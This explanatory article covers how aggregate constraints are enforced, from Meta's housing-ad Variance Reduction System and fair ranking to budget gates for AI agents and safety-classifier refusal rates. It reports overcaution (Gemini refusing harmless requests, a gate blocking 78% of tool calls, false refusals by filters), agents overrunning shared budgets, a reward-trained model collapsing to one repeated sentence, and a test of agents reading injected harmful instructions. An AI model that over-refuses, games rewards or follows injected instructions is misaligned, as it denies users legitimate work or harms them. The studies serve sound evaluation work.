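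### A controller that doesn't see race or sex

When someone scrolls to a place where an ad can appear, Meta holds an auction. Each ad's total is the advertiser's bid plus a quality score, and the Variance Reduction System multiplies the bid before the two are added. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 2 and a quality score of 1, and its strongest rival has a total of 3.6. The housing ad loses with a total of 3, but if the system multiplies its bid by 1.5, its total is 4 and it wins.

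Timmaraju and colleagues describe the controller that makes these changes. Its inputs are a list of numbers summarising the person's activity on Meta's services and the direction of the ad's latest measured gap, such as "too few women". It doesn't receive anyone's sex or race.

The controller learns from batch totals. Suppose an ad has reached too few women, and its next ten impressions go to seven women and three men. The batch scores 7 − 3 = 4. A neural network scores each of the ten people, and training adjusts the network so that their scores add up to about 4. Over many batches, people whose activity resembles the women's in the data get higher scores, and the controller learns to raise bids for them when an ad has reached too few women.

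In effect, the controller uses behaviour as a stand-in for sex or race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system achieves its goal, the result is the same as using the demographic data directly. Whether the two approaches would differ legally depends on the rules about means discussed earlier.

Separate controllers for sex and race each vote on whether to raise a bid, and a tie counts as a no. After a no, one version of the system leaves the bid unchanged and another lowers it. The size of each change is fixed in advance. Based on past auctions, an increase is large enough to put a housing ad first about 40% of the time, and a decrease is large enough to put it last about 85% of the time. Unlike an energy shield, the controller responds only to the direction of the gap, not its size.

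Meta tested both versions on live auctions for two weeks. The version that only raises bids cut the share of ads with a gap above 10 points by 54% for sex and 30% for estimated race. The version that also lowers bids cut it by 76% and 54%. These are relative reductions, so if 20% of ads had a gap above 10 points for sex, the second version would have left about 5%. In simulations, the second version had cut the share by 92% and 68%. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the difference to the demands of running the system live and to the simulator's simplified auctions.

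### What the settlement required

The settlement doesn't require every ad to stay within a limit. It sets a minimum for *coverage*, the share of housing ads whose gap is within 5 or 10 points, over reporting periods of four months. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed the same. For ads with at least 300 impressions, the first report and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) give these figures:

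| Gap | Target, early 2023 | Result | Target since December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10 points | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, within 5 points | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, within 10 points | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, within 5 points | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta also met the slightly higher targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. A stricter target makes sense for these ads because chance affects them less. If the eligible audience were evenly split between men and women and a coin toss decided which group got each impression, the gap would exceed 5 points for about 7% of ads with 300 impressions, but only about 0.1% of ads with 1,000.

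The reviewer is Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated coverage from totals that Meta supplied for each ad and got exactly the same figures. It also checked Meta's calculations on an invented population of 10 million users. In a further check, it recalculated coverage by counting every ad with incomplete or inconsistent data as a failure. In the latest period, this lowered the result for estimated race at the 10-point limit from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target. These checks make arithmetic errors unlikely, but they can't show whether Meta's totals match what users saw.

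### An outside test

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system by buying ads, without Meta's help. They ran each ad in pairs, with one copy labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and the other unlabelled. Advertisers have to label real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for other things, including a hair product, golf and two universities. They ran 36 pairs, covering every combination of six ads, two traits and three audiences. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and had equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

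Without the system, the racial gap was above 10 points in all 18 comparisons. With it, the gap was below 10 points in all 18 and below 5 in 15. The gender gap needed less correction because it was already below 5 points in 15 of 18 comparisons.

Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's benchmark, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with the system on. This partly assumes what the test is meant to show, because those ads will tend to be close to their own average. But a separate check supports the estimate. Meta had matched a larger share of the white voters to accounts than of the Black voters, so the audience was about 43% Black, and on average 42% of the labelled ads' impressions went to Black users.

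Meta chose to extend the system to employment and credit ads, where the settlement sets no targets. The system seems to do much less for these ads. When the researchers labelled the hair product ad as housing, Black users received 43% to 44% of its impressions. They received 55% to 60% with an employment or credit label, not far below the 60% to 65% without any label. This comparison used only one ad, with three audiences.

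The system also made ads more expensive and reduced their reach. With the same budget, an ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product ad, both groups saw it less. A controller that lowers bids whenever it doesn't raise them could produce this result, though the cause can't be determined from the experiment. Because the two copies of each ad had different audiences, to keep them from competing with each other, they may have faced different competition. The system also takes a few hours to start working, so results from a one-day test may not hold for longer campaigns.

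As an alternative, the researchers split the $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than the Variance Reduction System did, at a lower cost per person. But the settlement bars Meta from letting housing advertisers target people by race or sex, so Meta would have to split the budget itself. It would then openly use the group data that its controller now uses only indirectly.

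Imana and colleagues also found weaknesses in the settlement's terms:

- The gap counts impressions, not people. If an ad is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex receives half the impressions.
- Coverage counts every ad equally, however many people see it. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. A platform with a similar mix of housing ads could meet an 81% target while leaving most impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta does this.
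- A platform can close a gap by showing the ad to fewer people in the group that sees it more, with no benefit to anyone else.

### After June 2026

In January 2023, the Justice Department said that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Meta agreed to meet the coverage targets and submit reports only until then, so the settlement no longer requires either. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since, or how strongly it corrects bids if it has. The department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by the reviewer, the latest covering the period to August 2024. A similar new agreement seems unlikely for now because the federal government has retreated from disparate impact.

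### Why rankings need correcting over time

A job site or shop that ranks people or products has a more severe version of the same problem, because only one of them can be first and most users look mainly at the top of a list. If two candidates suit a job almost equally well, sorting by score puts the slightly better one first in every search, and that candidate gets most of the attention. The site can share first place between them only by varying the order from one ranking to the next.

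Biega, Gummadi and Weikum proposed this in *Equity of Attention* (2018). Their aim, called amortised fairness, is that the total attention each item receives over many rankings should be proportional to its total relevance. Let Aᵢ be the attention that item i has received so far and Rᵢ its relevance summed over the same rankings. Unfairness is then

Σ | Aᵢ − Rᵢ |

Suppose candidates Ana and Ben appear in the same searches, with relevance 0.6 and 0.4, and users look only at the first result. If Ana is always first, then after five searches attention is 5 and 0, while relevance adds up to 3 and 2. The gaps give an unfairness of 2 + 2 = 4, which grows with every search. A platform can instead choose the order that leaves the lowest unfairness after each search. In the first search, putting Ana first leaves 0.8 and putting Ben first leaves 1.2, so Ana goes first. In the second, putting Ben first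 leaves 0.4 and putting Ana first leaves 1.6, so Ben goes first. After five searches, the order is Ana, Ben, Ana, Ben, Ana, and unfairness is zero.

Biega and colleagues also limit how much quality any single ranking may lose. A common measure of quality gives second place 63% of the weight of first. By this measure, a ranking with Ben first has (0.4 + 0.63 × 0.6)/(0.6 + 0.63 × 0.4), or about 91%, of the quality of the best order. The swap is therefore allowed if the minimum is 90%. If the minimum is 95%, Ben can never be placed first, so unfairness keeps growing. In simulations with Airbnb listings, the method reduced unfairness with little loss of quality, while unfairness accumulated when listings were sorted by relevance alone.

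*Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik and colleagues, 2020) uses a proportional controller, which makes a larger correction when the accumulated error is larger. The system ranks items by their relevance plus a bonus. The bonus is a constant λ times how far the item's group has fallen behind in exposure per unit of merit.

Ben is ranked first once the bonus exceeds 0.2, the difference in relevance. Each search with Ana first raises Ana's exposure per unit of merit by 1/0.6 = 1.67, so after three searches Ana is 5 units ahead. With λ = 0.05, Ben's total is then 0.4 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.65, and Ben is first in the fourth search. That raises Ben's exposure per unit of merit by 1/0.4 = 2.5, which halves the difference. From then on, Ben is first in two of every five searches, and in 39 of the first 100. The controller never fully makes up for the slow start, but the accumulated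 difference stays below 6 units, so the average difference per search shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of searches. Morik and colleagues prove this rate in general, provided that some series of rankings can satisfy the requirement.

Their method also has to estimate relevance from clicks. Items near the top get more clicks because more people see them, so the method gives extra weight to clicks on items further down. They tested it with simulated readers of left- and right-leaning news and with real film ratings, where they grouped films by five production companies. In both tests, it brought exposure close to the target with a small loss in ranking quality. Neither test involved people responding to the corrected rankings.

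### LinkedIn's recruiter searches

LinkedIn took a simpler approach for recruiters who search its members for job candidates. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a step that reorders the results after the usual ranking. If a gender makes up a share p of the members who match the search, then for every k, the first k results must include at least p × k people of that gender, rounded down.

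The version LinkedIn used online fills one place at a time. If a gender is below its minimum, the next place goes to its highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, the place goes to the best remaining candidate whose gender hasn't reached its maximum, which is p × k rounded up. Suppose 40% of matching candidates are women, and the usual ranking begins with four men, then a woman, a man and another woman. The first two places go to men. The top three must include at least one woman (0.4 × 3 = 1.2, rounded down), so the third place goes to the woman who was fifth. The fourth goes to a man and the fifth to the woman who was seventh.

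In an online test in 2018, the share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. Business measures, such as the number of messages recruiters sent and candidates accepted, didn't change significantly. LinkedIn then introduced the method for all users of its recruiting product worldwide. The fairness figures measure who appeared in the results, not who got an interview or a job.

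This enforcer applies the requirement to each search separately and keeps no record of earlier searches. For the first place, the minimum is zero for both genders unless all the candidates are of the same gender. So if the best-scoring candidate is a man in every search, a man always comes first. Balancing the first place across searches would take a running count like those of Biega or Morik and their colleagues.

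In 2021, MIT Technology Review still described the method as part of LinkedIn's recruiting product. In 2023, LinkedIn researchers published a broader framework that separates equal treatment by an algorithm from the fairness of the product as a whole. It is unclear whether the 2018 method still runs unchanged. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva et al., 2023) describes a newer deployment at Pinterest that brings a wider range of skin tones into fashion and beauty results. In live tests, the results became more diverse, and measures of usefulness stayed the same or improved.

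### Who measures, and over what period

| | What it balances | When it applies | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, housing ads | Each ad's impressions by sex and estimated race, against the eligible audience | Over each ad's run, with coverage judged every four months | A reviewer Meta pays, using Meta's totals, until June 2026 |
| Meta, employment and credit ads | The same | Over each ad's run, with no public target | Nobody under the settlement |
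| LinkedIn, recruiter searches | Gender in the top results, against matching candidates | In each search | LinkedIn |
| Pinterest | Skin tones in the results | In each set of results | Pinterest |

Of these systems, only Meta's housing system steered a running total towards a target that someone outside the company had agreed to and could enforce. It is also the only one with a published test by independent researchers. Anyone can advertise on Facebook, so Imana and colleagues could run their main comparison by buying at most $1,440 of ads. LinkedIn's and Pinterest's figures come from experiments on their own users, which outsiders can't repeat.

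## How can language models and AI agents meet such requirements?

The enforcers described so far see every decision in a sequence, but a language model that serves a million users normally receives only one conversation at a time. It has no record of how often it has refused requests today, which people it has drawn in other images, or how much money other copies of it have spent.

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that a system can always act validly only if, for everything it might observe, at least one action is valid in every situation that would look the same to it. Suppose a company's AI agents may pay out at most $1,000 a day in refunds, and a customer asks for $50. The conversation looks the same whether the agents have already paid out $400 or $990. Only refusing is valid in both cases, so an agent that can't see the total must refuse to be sure of respecting the cap. If k situations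 look the same and each needs a different answer, even the best guesser is right with probability 1/k.

More reasoning doesn't help a model that lacks a fact it needs. In one of Heng's experiments, several teams changed and restored a shared setting, and a model had to name its current version. The model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the last change. When it couldn't, it solved 12 to 17, compared with about 13 expected from guessing. Longer reasoning, reviewers and majority votes didn't significantly improve the score, but adding one sentence that stated the missing fact brought it back to 40.

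An outside component can get around the problem by keeping the count. The other solution is a model that gives each option the right probability on every call, which makes the total approximately right without a count.

### A gate that keeps the count

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies enforcers, or gates, that check an agent's tool calls, the requests through which a model sends emails, moves money or edits files. One rule caps how much an assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. To enforce it, the gate keeps a *keyed counter*, a separate total for each recipient on each day. If the cap is $500 and the assistant has already sent the landlord $400 today, the gate blocks another $150 to the landlord but allows $150 to the plumber, or $150 to the landlord tomorrow. The date has to come from a trusted clock.

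Ray proves that a gate can enforce a rule without changing runs that already follow it if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory is sufficient to recognise each violation at the step where it would happen. This resembles Schneider's theorem about enforcement by halting, except that the gate can block one action and let the agent continue.

Unlike the edit automata described earlier, the gate can't hold an action and release it later, so it can't enforce a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The theorem also assumes that a blocked action has no effect. This is true of a transfer but not of a loan decision, since blocking an acceptance amounts to a refusal and changes the acceptance rate.

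Designers may also want to know in advance whether a set of rules can ever block anything. A program can check this if counters only go up and the rules compare them with fixed limits. Once a counter has passed its limit, its exact value no longer matters, and a single example recipient is enough to show that a rule can be broken. But if the rule language allows two counters that can also go down and be tested for zero, no algorithm can answer the question for every set of rules, because two such counters can simulate any computer program. Letting refunds lower the totals can make rules much harder to analyse, even though each rule is still easy to apply.

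### When blocking changes what the agent does next

A developer might test a gate by running it on logs of past tool calls made without a gate. Ray shows why this can mislead. Imagine two agents that each take two steps. For both, the first step is harmful 10% of the time, and the gate's classifier can't tell when. If the first step goes ahead, the second is always harmless, so the two agents produce identical logs.

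The two agents differ only in how they respond to a block, and no analysis of the logs could reveal this difference. After a block, the first agent does something harmless, while the second tries something harmful half the time. To prevent all harm, the gate has to block both agents' first step, which blocks an average of 0.9 harmless actions per run. It also has to block the second agent's second step, which raises that agent's average to 1.4.

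A gate that uses information from earlier steps can do better than one that doesn't. In a small model of an agent that retries after a block, Ray calculated the lowest expected cost of intervening while keeping the risk of harm to 5%. The cost was 0.55 for a gate that used the whole history, 0.86 for one that used only the current score and step number, and 1.14 for one with fixed thresholds.

Ray also ran a real agent, based on a model with 7 billion parameters, on tasks in which the data it reads may contain harmful instructions. The gates were language models of two sizes:

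| Gate | Runs with harm | Tool calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 of 949 | None | 25.4% |
| 3 billion parameters | 4 of 949 | 78% | 18.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | 30 of 949 | 12% | 24.3% |

The smaller model prevented most of the harm, but it did so by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The larger model's effect wasn't statistically significant.

In another 389 pairs of runs on the same tasks, the larger model's gate prevented harm in 29 pairs, but in 22 others harm occurred only with the gate. Some of those 22 may reflect random differences between runs. Still, a test on the old logs could have counted only the 29, because the harm in the other 22 does not appear in those logs.

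### Ten agents and one budget

Suppose ten agents share a daily budget of $1,000 and have already spent $950. All ten check the total at the same moment. Each correctly calculates that $50 remains and spends it, which brings the total to $1,450. If n agents all check the total before any of them spends, and r dollars remain, they can overspend by (n − 1) × r dollars.

The record may not show the problem. If two agents each add $50 to the $950 they read and save the result, the record shows $1,000 instead of $1,050. *S-Bus* (2026) calls this pattern a structural race condition, in which two agents read the same version of a record and both save changes based on it, the second without rereading the record after the first change.

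The remedy is to reserve money before spending it. The gate checks the total and sets the money aside in one indivisible step. The first agent reserves $50, which brings the committed total to $1,000, and the gate refuses the other nine. If the task costs only $30, the gate releases the remaining $20 for other agents. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents, distinguishes reservations from simple checks, which reject oversized requests but set nothing aside. Its reservations cover the maximum a call could use. If a call fails and its usage is unknown, the system counts the maximum as used.

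Khan tested the race with three agents sharing a budget of 60 units. Each call used 23 units, but the software estimated 31. With only a check, all three agents ran and together used 69 units in each of 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation, only one agent could start, because two estimates came to 62 units, and usage stayed within the budget in every trial. The trials were nearly identical, so they demonstrate the mechanism but give little evidence of how often the race happens in practice. Khan did find 11 cases of it in the catalogue of reported problems.

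Reservations waste some capacity. After the first call in Khan's test, 37 units were left, enough for another agent to start if it tried again. Khan's standard estimator for live use left an even larger margin, reserving on average about six times the amount actually used.

Splitting a budget among agents removes the need for a shared counter. In *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, an agent that hands work to another also hands over part of its budget, so the two can't both spend the same money. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $100 could hand over −$50 and end up with $150.

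Fixed shares are simple but inflexible. When Khan divided the 60 units equally, each of the three agents got 20, less than the estimate of 31, and none could start. With 100 units, each got 33 and all finished.

It is tempting to just show agents the running total. Heng tried this with teams of three agents (a planner, an executor and a verifier) that could run at most 20 commands between them:

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit |
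|---|---|
| No help | 5 of 5 |
| Agents see the live count | 4 of 5 |
| Software refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Executor may run 14 commands, verifier 6 | 0 of 5 |

Showing the teams the count reduced the median number of commands from 70 to 29, but that was still too many. Enforcing the limit didn't reduce the teams' average progress on the task. With five runs per arrangement and a single model, the experiment can't give precise rates. An earlier version failed because the software limited a different quantity from the one the test measured, so the teams ran 22 to 67 commands without being stopped.

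Such a shared counter only determines when to stop. To make the budget last all day, the gate could add a shadow price.

### Steps that pass and totals that drift

Many checks on agents compare each action with a fixed list of rules, without keeping a count. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) simulated an agent whose behavior changed over 300 steps. In the first 50 steps, 72% of its actions were low-risk, such as reading a file. In the last 50, 26% were low-risk and 70% were medium-risk, such as writing and sending. The rule checker reported no violations.

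This result was certain in advance because none of the simulated agent's actions were forbidden. Fernandez proves more generally that checks on individual actions can't determine whether the overall mix of actions is still acceptable, and suggests that this applies to every practical enforcement system. But the proof doesn't cover systems that keep totals, such as Ray's gate. A simple count would have caught this drift, because if low-risk actions still made up 72% of the total, the chance of seeing 13 or fewer of them in 50 steps would be less than one in a billion.

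Heng's experiments include failures that depend on a combination of steps. In a simulation of a phone company's customer service, an agent looked up a fact, the fact changed, and the agent acted on the old version. Conventional checks allowed this in all 10 runs because each action was permitted when the agent took it. Software that compared what the agent had read with the current record prevented the error every time.

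In another test, separate model calls matched terms between pairs of vocabularies. One call might match "author" in the first vocabulary to "writer" in the second, another "writer" to "contributor" in the third, and another "contributor" to "reviewer" back in the first. Each match looks plausible, but together they make authors and reviewers the same thing. Of 40 combined results, nine contained such a conflict, and all nine were found only by checking the whole network rather than each pair. The automatic repair then removed 47 matches, which slightly lowered overall matching quality.

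### Getting the probabilities right on each call

A model can meet a requirement like "half of the biographies should be about women" without keeping count if each biography has a 50% chance of being about a woman. Developers usually train a model towards a goal by rewarding individual outputs, but a reward for a single biography can't specify that half of them should be about women. Rewarding biographies of women pushes the share towards 100%.

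Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, set the target for the distribution of outputs instead. Among all distributions that meet the target, they look for the one that differs least from the original model, by a standard measure called KL divergence. If a(x) is the original probability of text x, and φ(x) is 1 if the text is about a woman and 0 otherwise, the solution is

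p(x) = a(x) × e^(λφ(x)) / Z

where λ sets the strength of the correction and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The original model in their experiment wrote about women 7.4% of the time. To reach 50%, each biography of a woman has to become 0.926/0.074, or about 12.5, times as likely relative to the others. The relative probabilities of any two biographies of women stay the same, as do those of any two biographies of men, so the model keeps its style and range of subjects.

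The formula gives the right weight for a finished text, but a language model writes one word at a time. Khalifa and colleagues therefore trained a second model to imitate the ideal distribution. This model drew sample texts and learned more from those the formula gave more weight.

The imitation only partly succeeded. The share of women rose from 7.4% to about 36%, when the target was 50%. With four targets at once, the model came close on the two professions it had to write about less often. Sportspeople fell from 19.5% to 11.9% and businesspeople from 10.9% to 10.2%, with a target of 10% for each. Scientists rose from 1.5% to only about 20%, when the target was 40%.

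The experiments also showed that when training rewards single outputs, a model can learn to repeat one output that meets the requirement. In a separate test, every text had to be very positive. A model trained to maximise the formula's weight as a reward wrote the same sentence, which met this requirement, in all 10,000 samples.

Khalifa and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model by today's standards. More recent models can be given a target distribution in the prompt, but they don't reliably follow it. For example, a model asked to toss a coin may favour heads. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) proposes that the model first write a random string and then work out its choice from it. To act with a 30% chance, the model could add up the string's character codes, divide by 10 and act if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. Alternatively, the application can draw a random number and tell the model the result.

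Even exact probabilities don't guarantee an exact total, as the earlier fair-coin example showed. An average can also hide a pattern. For example, a model that always portrays nurses as women and engineers as men meets a target of 50% women if users ask about both equally often.

### When every image has to represent the whole

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, three weeks after introducing the feature. Users had found that it showed historical figures such as the US Founding Fathers as people of colour (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

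Raghavan (2024) explained the error on behalf of Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those for a specific historical setting or "a white veterinarian with a dog". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

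Variety is a property of a collection of images, such as a thousand pictures of football players, and a single picture of a historical event can't make up for what the others lack. Setting one target for all images together wouldn't solve this. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 requests are for particular men from history, and the target is 50% women overall. If the model draws those 100 correctly, 500 of the other 900 images, or about 56%, have to show women, so pictures of "a doctor" would have to include more women to offset the pictures of George Washington. The target should apply only to requests that leave the choice open, which means something has to determine whether each request does.

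### Answering as a policy

A model can also take other conversations into account without seeing them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's model Claude should behave, suggests imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message and asking which response would be best for the whole group. It compares Claude's decisions to policies because all of these people would get much the same answer.

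One of its examples is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined. Most people who ask this are curious or want to stay safe, the information is easy to find, and the few who mean harm gain little from the answer. The document therefore favours answering. It recommends more caution if someone asks for detailed instructions for making the gas, because that request is likely to come from a different mix of people, who would use the answer differently.

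Whether answering does more good than harm depends on the size of the benefits and harms as well as the share of users with bad intentions. Suppose an answer is worth 1 unit to each honest user and lets each malicious user do h units of additional harm. If one user in 1,000 is malicious, answering does more good than harm as long as h is below 999. The document doesn't give this formula, but its examples of extreme cases are consistent with it. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million would misuse them, and others are fine even if most users mean harm.

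The document applies the same reasoning to opinions. It warns that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them all towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. These passages describe what Anthropic wants but aren't evidence of how consistently Claude follows them.

This approach works when the right answer depends on who is likely to ask, but it can't keep a total within a limit. Recommending a quiet mountain path to 100 people does no harm, but recommending it to 10,000 might ruin it. If the model's only input is a single conversation, it has no count of how many people have already heard about the path.

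### How often do safety filters refuse harmless requests?

Companies often put a separate classifier in front of a model to block dangerous requests. The classifier's false-refusal rate is an aggregate over many requests, and it depends on which total the mistakes are divided by. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and the classifier blocks 90 of them along with 0.1% of the harmless ones. It refuses about 1,090 requests, of which about 1,000 are harmless. Those mistakes are 0.1% of harmless requests but about 92% of refusals.

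Published refusal rates for deployed classifiers usually cover all traffic. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that its filters against questions about dangerous weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a later version, or 500 in every million requests. These figures include correct refusals, but since harmful requests are rare, most of the refusals could be mistakes.

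Tests on selected examples can produce much higher blocking rates. Ray asked 23 models to judge 97 harmless and 35 harmful instructions, and used conformal risk control to set each model's threshold. With a limit of 5% on missed harmful instructions, every threshold blocked everything. This follows from the sample size alone. Each threshold was based on half the data, which included only 17 or 18 harmful examples, and the method counts the next case as a miss. The calculated miss rate is therefore at least 1/19, or 5.3%, which is above the limit however good the model is. With a limit of 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of harmful instructions but blocked 78% of harmless ones.

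A company can check for false refusals by having people review the requests its classifier blocked. If the classifier blocks 0.05% of requests, that means reviewing 500 in every million. The harmful requests it let through are much harder to find, because they are among the other 999,500.
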